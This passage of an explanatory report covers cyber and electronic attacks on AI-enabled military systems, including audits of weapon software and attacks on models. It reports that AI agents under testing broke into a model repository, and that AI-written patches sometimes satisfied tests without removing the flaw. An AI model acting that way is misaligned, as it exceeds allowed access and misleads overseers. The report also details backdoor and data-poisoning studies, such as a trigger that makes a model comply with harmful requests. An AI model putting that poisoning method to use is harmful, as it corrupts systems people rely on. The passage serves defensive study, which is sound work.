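# Cyber and electronic warfare against AI-enabled military systems

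## What are cyber and electronic warfare, and why do they now overlap?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in drones, sensors and decision-support programs that fuse data and propose assessments or actions to a human commander. All of these run on computers, and most exchange data by radio. An opponent can therefore attack them with cyber operations, which work through code and data, or with electronic warfare, which works through the electromagnetic spectrum, the range from radio waves through infrared and visible light to gamma rays. Both sets of methods are older than military AI. An opponent can also attack the AI model itself, but usually has to use one of these methods to gain access first, for example to the training data they want to corrupt.

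### The basic terms

A cyber operation uses code or data to spy on, alter or disable a system. For example, an intruder might log in to a depot's server with a stolen password and change the delivery schedule. The U.S. Army's August 2021 field manual on cyber and electronic warfare, *FM 3-12*, defines cyberspace broadly to include the internet, telecommunications networks, computer systems and "embedded processors and controllers". By that definition, the chip that moves a drone's rudder is part of cyberspace even if the drone never connects to the internet.

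Electronic warfare (many US and NATO documents now call it "electromagnetic warfare") means using the electromagnetic spectrum, or denying it to an enemy, to attack, protect or gather intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) divides it into three parts. Electronic attack degrades or denies an enemy's use of the spectrum, for example by drowning out a drone pilot's radio with a truck-mounted transmitter. Electronic protection keeps the spectrum open to one's own side, for instance with a radio that hops between frequencies in a pattern the enemy cannot predict. Electronic support finds and catalogues emissions, such as when three direction finders each take a bearing on an enemy transmitter to locate it where the lines cross.

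Electronic warfare support does no damage itself, but artillery can use it to find targets. *Electromagnetic warfare on the current and future battlefield*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, notes that any sensor or radio that transmits can give away its unit's position.

Most electronic attacks on radios, radars and navigation use jamming or spoofing. Jamming drowns out a wanted signal with a stronger one, so the receiver loses it. Withington (2025), in the trade supplement *Electronic Warfare*, compares it to a concert where the band is too loud for you to follow what a friend is saying.

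Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, and it requires more knowledge of the target. Withington gives the example of a radar, which sends out a pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300,000 kilometres per second, so an echo that returns after 0.0025 seconds has covered about 750 kilometres out and back, and the aircraft that reflected it is about 375 kilometres away. If that aircraft records the pulse and transmits copies timed to arrive after 0.0012 seconds, the radar screen shows a second aircraft at roughly half the distance. If the real aircraft gradually shifts the timing, the false aircraft appears to move.

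Signals from GPS and other navigation satellites travel tens of thousands of kilometres and are very weak when they reach the ground. A nearby transmitter can jam them by drowning them out, or spoof them by sending false timing signals from which the receiver computes a false position.

The Army's 2021 manual has a separate entry for "electromagnetic intrusion", the insertion of energy into transmission paths to deceive or confuse. Its first example is an impostor who breaks into the enemy's radio traffic and poses as the enemy's own headquarters. In its second example, intrusion can compromise the neural network, a kind of trained model, in an aircraft's flight control system, so Army doctrine already recognized in 2021 that a signal can attack an AI model.

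### Why they grew up as separate crafts

Electronic warfare is much older than cyber warfare. Clara Le Gargasson and James Black trace it to the early 1900s, when intercepted naval radio traffic helped Japan defeat Russia in 1905 (RAND commentary, November 2025; also on the site of UNDEF, an Argentine defence university, as *Guerra electromagnética, el punto ciego de la OTAN*). During the Cold War, NATO regarded control of the spectrum as vital for collecting intelligence and getting aircraft through Warsaw Pact defences, according to *NATO Confronts the Challenge of a Congested and Contested Spectrum* (Scott, 2023). Electronic warfare specialists thought about antennas, transmitter power, terrain and distance, whereas cyber operators, who came decades later, think about accounts, software versions and connections between machines.

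The two also work from different places. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that separate organisations had made sense because electronic warfare happens very locally while cyber operators work remotely. (Clark added that the split is "really problematic" when it comes to running programmes.)

Cyber and electronic attacks also carry different risks. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point studied the boundary between them at the Army's request, and *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difference in risk to what confines an action. Transmitter power and line of sight usually keep an electronic attack within a known area. A cyber operation can spread wherever connections and compatible software allow, possibly through a third party's network in another country. Commanders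 therefore need different permissions for each. Silver Andre, who heads the Estonian cyber training range CR14, told Withington that cyber effects may need "high level legal and political approval", whereas a tactical unit may have the authority to jam.

In 2014, the US Army put cyber and electronic warfare into one field manual. Defense One's *How the Army Plans to Fight a War Across the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (2014) questioned whether roadside bombs, which soldiers counter by jamming, had much in common with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic. That doubt was fair at the time, but it is harder to justify now because the equipment in both fields has changed.

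### What joined them

The first change was that radios began using computers to process signals, which older sets tuned, filtered and decoded with fixed circuits. In a digital radio, a computer turns zeros and ones into an outgoing signal, and a computer in the receiving radio turns the wave back into zeros and ones. Radars and satellite navigation receivers work in much the same way. A software-defined radio goes furthest, because changing its program can give it a new type of signal. Since software in these receivers processes whatever the antenna picks up, an attacker can attempt an RF-enabled cyberattack, in which harmful data arrives in a radio transmission instead of over a wired network. A cyberattack can also affect what a radio transmits, because whoever controls its software controls its transmissions.

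Weapons also began to receive software updates, as office computers do, and electronic warfare now depends on them. In a U.S. Army procedure called reprogramming, specialists alter the software of jammers and target-sensing systems after the enemy changes equipment or tactics. A jamming crew with outdated software may fail against a newer radar. The crew therefore relies on the computers that store and deliver the new version, and those computers are a target for cyber operations.

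Cyber and electronic warfare also overlap because so much military equipment is now connected. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, says electronic warfare has gone from a niche speciality to a concern of every branch because every soldier now carries electronic equipment. Sensors that once served a single vehicle now feed a shared picture. When NATO (2026) announced its first alliance-wide strategy for communication networks, it called 5G, 6G and satellite links vital to deterrence and defence, and said they make AI-based command possible, among other things. Commercial companies own many of those satellites. Software-defined radios, commercial satellites and cloud-linked data centres each pose both radio and network problems, and Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*,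 a study for the Atlantic Council, identifies them as the places where the distinction between a cyber and a conventional attack begins to blur.

### How doctrine treats the two together

The US Army manual defines cyber and electronic warfare separately but has one staff plan and coordinate both, through a process called cyberspace electromagnetic activities (CEMA). Britain uses the same term and has reorganised further. Withington describes a new CEMA command, and the UK Defence Journal notes that the government's 2025 defence review recognised cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum as a distinct military domain. Russian doctrine defines electronic warfare more broadly. *Adapting to the Spectrum* (Mendenhall, Crenshaw and colleagues, 2026), written by four American officers for Air University Press, quotes a Swedish assessment that Russia counts computers, data storage and energy supply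 as valid targets of electronic warfare.

Within the US Army, people have tried to draw an exact line between electronic attack and cyberattack, and the attempts have gone badly. Earlier studies asked whether an action ran code on the target, or how many machines lay between attacker and target. They coined terms for the awkward cases, and each new case needed another exception. Olson and colleagues conclude that a clean separation is infeasible. They suggest describing a transmission by four layers:

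- power, the strength of the signal;
- waveform, its shape and timing;
- protocol, the rules by which two devices exchange data;
- message, the content.

Plain noise jamming works at the level of power. A transmission that misuses Wi-Fi's rules to disconnect a device works at the level of protocol, and false telemetry works at the level of the message. All three are radio transmissions, but the last two depend on understanding how the target's software handles data. To judge risk, Olson and colleagues would have commanders ask how the effect reaches its target, how far it spreads afterwards, and how much of the outcome they can know before launch. They treat the question of who may give the order as a legal one that better vocabulary will not answer. That question matters in practice because the label on an action can determine who pays for it and who may authorise it.

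NATO has declared cyberspace a domain of operations alongside land, sea, air and space. *Cyber-Electromagnetic Domain*, an article from JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air power centre, describes some members as already combining cyber and electronic warfare under the CEMA label. American doctrine gives the electromagnetic spectrum a lower status, calling it a "maneuver space" rather than a domain.

Kunertova writes that electromagnetic warfare "in the West" gets too little attention and remains "largely subservient to or stovepiped from cyber", meaning ranked below it or kept separate from it. This complaint is often made about NATO, but hers covers the West more broadly. The evidence that electromagnetic warfare is neglected is stronger than the evidence that it is subordinate to cyber. One of the two works she cites, a commentary by Le Gargasson and Black, attributes the neglect to two decades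 of counterinsurgency in Afghanistan and Iraq and to European reliance on American equipment. The version UNDEF carries does not discuss how cyber ranks against electromagnetic warfare. Mendenhall and colleagues also find NATO behind in electronic protection, but they do not attribute the lag to cyber.

### A notional drone

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone, built from common parts, can illustrate the overlap. It is unarmed and has a wingspan of about three metres. Two soldiers launch it from a field, and it flies for several hours over enemy-held ground. It carries a camera, a satellite navigation receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation so that the autopilot can estimate the drone's position for a while without an outside signal. An onboard AI model detects vehicles in the video, and the drone sends back only the frames that contain them because its radio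 link is too narrow for the full video. Every few weeks, engineers at a data centre retrain the model on footage from earlier flights and send out a new version.

The system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into the system, take something out, or disturb it. For example, an attacker can send a false navigation signal, intercept video, or dazzle the camera with a laser. The attack surface extends well beyond the aircraft.

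Anyone within range or line of sight can affect a system's antennas and sensors without breaking into anything, by jamming or spoofing signals, dazzling cameras or hiding vehicles under netting. The experts Kunertova consulted considered blinding reconnaissance sensors one of the most likely attacks on military AI.

The receivers behind the antennas turn waves into bits. An outsider can reach them by sending a transmission in the format they expect. The manufacturer, or someone who has infiltrated it, can also reach them by leaving a hidden function in the hardware. Russian forces reportedly exploited such a function in 2014, in radios that had been supplied to Ukraine.

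The internal data bus is the shared wiring over which the autopilot, camera, radio and motor controllers exchange messages. An enemy on the ground cannot reach it directly, but a maintenance technician can plug into it, and any attached component can send messages on it. Many such buses do not verify which component sent a message, so a compromised component can send messages that appear to come from another.

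The operating system divides the processor and memory among the drone's programs. Suppliers, a technician with a memory card, or an intruder who has got code in through another layer can all affect it. Whoever controls the operating system usually controls everything that runs on it.

A drone's AI model is a program that takes in video frames and returns labels such as "truck" or "tank". An enemy on the ground can attack it by changing what the camera sees, and someone with access to the drone's storage can change or copy the model's file.

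A drone's control link carries commands to the drone and sends pictures back. Anyone in range can try to listen to the link, use it to locate the drone, or jam it. Sending false commands is harder and requires a weakness in the encryption or in the check on who is sending them. If the link runs through a commercial satellite, the satellite company's staff and anyone who breaks into the company's network could also access it.

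The ground station at the other end is a rugged laptop with an operator. It can be compromised like any office computer, through a deceptive email, an infected memory stick or theft. The station also reports to headquarters over a wider network, so an attacker on another continent may have a path to an aircraft that is out of range of their transmitters.

The last layer is the data centre where engineers train and update the model. Employees, contractors who label the footage, and intruders could all interfere with it. It is the furthest layer from the front, and a change made there reaches every drone that installs the next update.

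The owner might protect the data centre with an air gap, which means it has no direct network connection to outside networks. People would then have to carry the drone's footage in and the new model out on storage devices, so these transfers are also part of the attack surface.

### What the model adds

If a person watched the video instead of the model, most of this attack surface would remain, including the antennas, receivers, bus, operating system, control link, ground station and the office that issues software updates. The model adds to the surface through its own ingredients. Kunertova adopts a division of these into data, algorithms and computing power. The data are the examples from which a model learns, the algorithms are the procedures and learned numbers that turn an input into an answer, and the computing power comes from the processors that do the arithmetic. The learned numbers,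 called weights, make up most of the model file.

| New entry point | Ingredient | Who could reach it | Nearest equivalent on a drone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data | Anyone who supplies, labels or stores footage; an enemy who parades decoys before the camera | A list of target features that engineers write by hand |
| Model file | Algorithms | An intruder in the data centre or ground station; whoever recovers a crashed drone | The autopilot's program |
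| AI software libraries | Algorithms | The outside programmers who maintain them, or someone who takes over their accounts | Any other third-party code |
| Special processors | Computing power | Designers, factories and shippers | Any other chip |
| Update path for the model | All three | Whoever controls a step between the data centre and the aircraft | Ordinary software updates, probably less frequent |

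The right-hand column is relevant to a disagreement about whether military AI creates new vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *The defense sector confronts the growing convergence of cyber and kinetic domains*, an article sponsored by the contractor GDIT, reports a warning from Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, that the military introduces new vulnerabilities as it adopts algorithmic tools. Kunertova holds that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only graver consequences when someone exploits them. They can both be right. A model adds files, suppliers and deliveries that can be attacked, but a tampered software library is the same kind of vulnerability whether it serves a model or a map display.

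The training data fits her claim least well. An engineer can read a handwritten list of target features and spot a wrong entry, but nobody can read a trained model that way. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants, may therefore leave no line of code to find. The camera is another complication, although it was always an entry point and netting has always fooled human observers. When a model interprets the camera's images, an attacker can also use evasion attacks, which alter an input so that the model misreads it, perhaps with a pattern that would not confuse a person.

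Kunertova's evidence is expert opinion from interviews and a closed workshop in Washington, not system tests, but it helps show how much the new entry points matter relative to other weaknesses. Her experts judged the human operator the most vulnerable part of military AI, followed by data and algorithms, with computing power last. The four most likely attacks on their list, three of which do not involve the model file itself, were blinding sensors, using misinformation to confuse the algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and espionage in suppliers' laboratories.

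## Which ordinary computer flaws do AI-enabled weapons inherit?

The notional drone's AI model depends on ordinary software: a camera driver, the operating system, a library that does the model's arithmetic, and a program that decides which frames to transmit. The drone therefore still has accounts with passwords, rules about which programs may read which files, logs that need checking, and code that needs security updates.

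An intruder who controls the ground station's software may not need to attack the model. Someone with an administrator's password could delete the label "tank" after the model has correctly produced it, or raise the confidence score required for a detection to appear on the operator's screen. Either change would hide the tank from the operator even though the model had detected it. Testing the model's accuracy on sample images would not reveal the tampering.

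### What AI brings from commercial computing

Weapons relied on commercial code before they had AI. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, cites Pentagon reports that many weapon systems run commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws. AI adds more of this software, since few defence contractors write their own machine-learning code from scratch.

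Most developers build and run models with an open-source framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, a library that does the arithmetic of training and prediction. Anyone can read a framework's code and propose changes. The framework uses many smaller packages, for example to decode images or unpack archives, and separate groups of volunteers or companies maintain them. The drone's data centre decodes footage from many places, so an ordinary bug such as a memory error in an image decoder could let a malformed file run code there. Someone who takes over a maintainer's account could also publish a harmful version of a package, and projects that update automatically would install it.

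The weapon's engineers may not know that the package is in their product. Pentagon officials told GAO that programme offices similarly might not know which industrial control systems their weapons contained. These systems, an older technology, are computers that run equipment such as engines and valves.

Model-serving software loads a model and answers requests for its output, usually over a network. A small drone may not need it, because one program can call the model directly, but a headquarters where forty officers query the same language model does. The software is in most respects a web server and has the same flaws. Some popular serving programs ship with no login check because their developers assumed that only trusted machines could reach them. If a military network runs one with that setting unchanged, anyone who has compromised a single laptop on the network can use the model and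 perhaps read other officers' queries.

Developers often start from a model that someone else trained and published. The model file should contain only numbers, but some formats, including Python's widely used pickle, also store instructions for rebuilding the program objects that held those numbers. The computer carries out these instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can add code to such a file, and it will run with all the permissions of the person who opens the model. The model may still label trucks and tanks correctly. Poisoning the training data is a different attack, which changes the model's answers but leaves the software intact.

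Newer formats such as safetensors close this route by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout, though the buyer still has to check that the numbers are the ones the developer published. The sites that distribute models are also targets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a widely used model repository, as the evaluation group METR described the following month.

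Training also takes more processors than most armed forces own, so they often rent them from commercial cloud companies. The cloud company secures the buildings and machines, while the customer decides who holds the access keys and who can open each storage folder. If a programmer leaves a key in published source code, a mistake that has nothing to do with AI, that one key could expose the notional drone's footage, model file and update path.

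### What testers found in older weapons

The 2018 GAO review is the fullest public account of how well this kind of software resists attack in weapons, though it predates most military AI. GAO read the Pentagon's reports on cybersecurity tests of selected weapons between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed the offices running nine major programmes. Testers had found flaws that threatened the mission in nearly all the major programmes that went through operational testing in those years.

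In one case, two testers got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO included that figure to show how little effort the testers needed, though one test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security because a determined enemy can spend months on a password. On several weapons, the installers of commercial or open-source software had left the default password in place, and the testers looked it up on the internet.

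Having the right safeguard did not always protect a system. One system limited each user to the rights of their role but did not encrypt its internal messages, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in the traffic and log in with them. Another system kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could simply get near the equipment, such as a visitor touring a ship.

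Operators often missed the testers' intrusions. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected. A second team tried to be as conspicuous as possible and also went undetected. In a third test, the intrusion alarm worked, but it showed red so constantly that operators had stopped paying attention to it. When testers rebooted one weapon system to interrupt its mission, its operators did not suspect an attack because the system often crashed. Several systems had logged the testers' activity, but nobody read the logs.

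Flaws that programme officials already knew about are harder to excuse. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities an earlier assessment had found, and testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution, but a contractor's error had kept it from being implemented.

GAO did not name the weapons and did not pick its nine programme offices at random, so its review gives no failure rate for weapons in service. The systems were also still in development, and their builders could have fixed some flaws before delivery. On balance, GAO's evidence suggests that the tests understated the risk, although some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. The testers also worked under limits that a real attacker would not face. Most tests lasted between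 a few days and a few weeks, one team had only 41 hours, and another could not target the contractor's corporate network even though the weapon depended on it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reports progress since then, including more testing during development, but it also found that three of the five programmes it reviewed had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon warns in its own guidance that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it". If a contract for an AI component omitted these requirements, it would leave open questions that older weapons seldom raised, such as who has to replace a framework when someone finds a flaw in it, and how soon.

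GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps each write guidance on the subject, as the Air Force already had. The Army published its guidance in March 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials told GAO they expected to finish theirs by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after the recommendation. The Navy's guidance will also cover the Marine Corps.

### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 add

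Weapons programmes are still testing their cybersecurity late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) looked at 19 programmes on a Pentagon fast-track route meant to deliver prototypes or equipment within five years. Only 4 of the 19 had completed the recommended cybersecurity assessments, or planned to, before moving to the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 a year earlier. Among the largest conventional programmes, the number that did their assessments before key milestones fell, and the Pentagon's testing office stopped overseeing 90 of its 173 programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

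The Air Force plans to conduct two key cybersecurity tests of the B-52 bomber's new radar after production has started. If testers find a serious flaw then, engineers may have to change radars already built.

GAO also asked programmes about "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request for access, including requests from inside its own network. Most had no zero-trust strategy. Some said it did not apply to them because they used commercial off-the-shelf technology. This is an odd reason, because an attacker can buy the same technology and study it.

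The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General has studied the networks that weapons depend on for updates and data, not the weapons themselves. DoW OIG (2026) (the initials reflect the department's new secondary title, "Department of War") reviewed twelve of the office's own reports from 2019 to 2026 on how the department finds and repairs software flaws. The office had made 41 recommendations in those reports and confirmed action on all but 6, but it kept finding similar weaknesses in different parts of the department. For instance, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks had offered staff mobile applications with known vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run malicious code on Android phones. Contractors holding military information had failed to find and repair flaws promptly, even though their contracts required it. So in addition to GAO's point about contracts, someone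 has to check that suppliers do what their contracts require.

Checks on suppliers also have gaps. In April 2025 the same office, then signing as DoD OIG, reported that officials did not consistently collect self-attestations from outside software providers. These are weak evidence even when collected, because each company is vouching for its own secure development practices. DoD OIG's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) raised concerns about the government scheme that certifies commercial products. They came from an audit of how the Pentagon had dealt with vulnerabilities in Ivanti's remote-access software.

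### The Army's command prototype

Several of these problems turned up together in the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform (NGC2), which gives soldiers and commanders a shared, real-time picture built from many sensors and databases. It also hosts applications, some of them AI-based, from many companies. Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract in 2025 to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft, and had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

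On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report, gives the main findings. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of their security clearance or whether their job required it. The prototype kept no log of what users did, and it hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One application had 25 high-severity code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

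Those last figures may overstate the problem, because code scanners raise many false alarms and someone has to check the results. The access and logging faults are more serious, especially together. Normally, someone who steals a corporal's login can see only what the corporal may see, and investigators can check the log to find out what the thief opened. On the prototype, the thief could have opened everything, and investigators would have had no record to check. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could plausibly gain lasting access that nobody would detect, and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk".

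None of the reported faults involves an AI model. They are similar to those GAO described in 2018, though the logging fault is more basic, because the operators of the older weapons had logs and failed to read them. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, quotes Chiulli, who attributes the faults to an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

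Neither the companies nor the Army disputed that the faults had existed. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which is consistent with the memo because the reported code flaws were in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the Army sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and put mitigations in place. Collins' headline says the Army resolved the risks immediately, which goes further than Garciga's statement, since a mitigation can make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it from the code.

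An early prototype can be expected to have faults, and a security review is meant to find them. Whether the Army fixed them before relying on the system matters more. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the platform's common data layer, through which the applications share information, under a ten-year contract that DefenseScoop puts at up to $20 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) called this the first major award since the prototype stage.

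By August the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Officials had turned away vendors that could not meet the requirements. During one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and cut it off from the rest of the platform while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

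These measures address the memo's complaint about unassessed applications fairly directly. The quarantine also suggests that the Army can now see what applications are doing, though not necessarily that it logs what each user opens. This evidence is weaker than a test report because it comes from officials who were showing the system to invited reporters.

Axios also reports that an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly enter long, complex passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. People tend to find ways around security measures that get in their way, so the change may have made the tablets safer as well as easier to use. But a single login also gives anyone who picks up an unlocked tablet access to more, so the tablets' security depends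 on the background checks working.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone fixes them

Researchers and companies register publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic.

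AI tools have become much better at finding software vulnerabilities. Language models found under 20 per cent of those in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

These numbers describe civilian software. Code that a contractor writes for one missile seldom appears in a public catalogue, and outside researchers cannot scan it without a copy. The numbers apply to weapons to the extent that weapons share operating systems, frameworks and libraries with civilian computers, and AI components increase this overlap.

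After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, the software's maintainers have to write and release a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up these later steps. Anthropic runs Project Glasswing, in which selected partners use its models to look for flaws in important software. In October 2026 Anthropic reported more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities from its own scans, of which people had been able to review about 6,000.

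A month later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the criticism in Infosecurity Magazine.

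The figure of 217 out of 37,966 does not give the share of real flaws that have been repaired, because many of the findings still await human review and some are duplicates. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it misses whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. The number of fixes is therefore higher than 217, by an unknown amount. The review backlog is still real, and Anthropic itself calls human review the bottleneck.

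It is less clear how much attackers gain from all this. The Pentagon's inspectors (DoW OIG) warn that an enemy with access to the latest AI models would outpace the department's defences, and that attackers can now target a newly known flaw within hours. But in VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. The number of exploited flaws has still risen, because the total number of flaws is much larger.

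Among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. For 23 per cent of these flaws, VulnCheck found signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication, so the inspectors' "within hours" holds for some flaws but not for the typical one. Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who also wrote the critique of Glasswing, thinks AI discovery currently helps defenders more than attackers because it lets software producers find flaws first.

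Garrity's argument depends on defenders installing the fixes, and weapons programmes do this slowly. Officials from one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Careful testing matters because a bad update to a missile or an aircraft could kill people. Some weapons can also take new software only when they return to particular places, so even the 80-day median could pass before they are patched. Releasing a patch can also add to the danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of an open-source library to see what the maintainers repaired, and then look for systems that still run the old one.

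An AI component probably makes patches take longer to test. When engineers install a new version of a framework, the same model can produce different numbers from the same image, because the new version may do the arithmetic in a different order or round differently. The differences are usually tiny, but they can push a borderline detection over or under the threshold. A careful programme would therefore measure the model's accuracy again even after a security patch unrelated to the model.

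Using AI to write the patches might help, but few AI-written patches succeeded in a 2026 test for the software company 1Password. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. The models often blocked only some of those ways, or added code that satisfied the tests without removing the cause of the flaw.

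OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the success rate may already be out of date. The study's strict definition of success is still the right one for a weapon, because some of the failed patches fixed the immediate flaw but subtly changed the program's behaviour elsewhere. Weapons programmes spend months testing for this kind of error.

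## What weaknesses does the AI model itself add?

An AI model's answers depend on millions or billions of weights, which training adjusts until the model does well on its training examples. The model can still make errors on other inputs. An attacker can search for these errors or plant new ones during training.

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists four attacks on predictive models such as the notional drone's vehicle detector: poisoning, evasion, model stealing and membership inference (working out whether a particular item was in the training data). Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process.

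### Poisoning

To poison a model, an attacker must get altered examples into its training data but does not need access to the finished model or the weapon.

Crude poisoning might make the drone's model miss all tanks, which ordinary testing would reveal. A backdoor is harder to find. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, defines it as hiding triggers in selected training samples so that the model gives wrong answers only when a trigger is present. For example, someone who labels training footage might add pictures of tanks with a yellow emblem on the turret and label them "truck". Because no test image contains the emblem, the model could pass every accuracy test and still misidentify any tank the enemy paints with it.

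Researchers used to measure poisoning by the share of the training data an attacker controls, and for a large model even a small share is a lot of text. A model with 13 billion weights may train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To control 0.1 per cent of that, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. The team, which included the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's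 training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model, and the models produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The team got a similar result with fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the trigger worked. Fine-tuning is probably closer to military practice, since few armed forces will train a large language model from scratch.

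A backdoor that makes a model do something selective, such as leave a particular brigade out of summaries, might take more examples to plant than one that simply makes it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Poisoning was less practical in TNO's test on military images. Liezenga and colleagues assembled a small set of pictures of military vehicles and poisoned part of it with a conspicuous patterned square. The attack could succeed only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they question whether an enemy could do that. This does not necessarily conflict with the language-model result, because military image sets can be so small that a few hundred pictures are a substantial portion.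 People can also check a small set by eye more easily, and they would notice the squares.

Some poisoned training data contains nothing a person could notice. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples containing no German. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these examples and then asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German, even when the question mentioned Michael.

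The researchers then repeated the training with 100,000 clean lists added. The model had written these lists for other users, without the German instruction. The new copy gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned data alone did not produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues think the clean examples provide a contrast. When every example includes both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the data don't show which of the two goes with German, and training tends to link German to the number task. The clean examples involve the same task without the German influence, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the explanation.

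The team found the same effect in a small image classifier, which is closer to target recognition. They put a white patch on 500 training pictures of handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then misread about 10 per cent of other patched digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, it misread about 60 per cent of the patched digits.

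A military buyer might therefore check a contractor's footage by training a trial model on it, find nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create the backdoor by mixing in clean footage. Clean data is not always necessary, though. One of the small language models in the study learned to answer in German from a larger set containing only poisoned examples.

### Evasion

For an evasion attack, the attacker needs some influence over what the sensor records, and a copy of the model helps a great deal.

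Formally, x is an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and f(x) is the model's answer. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

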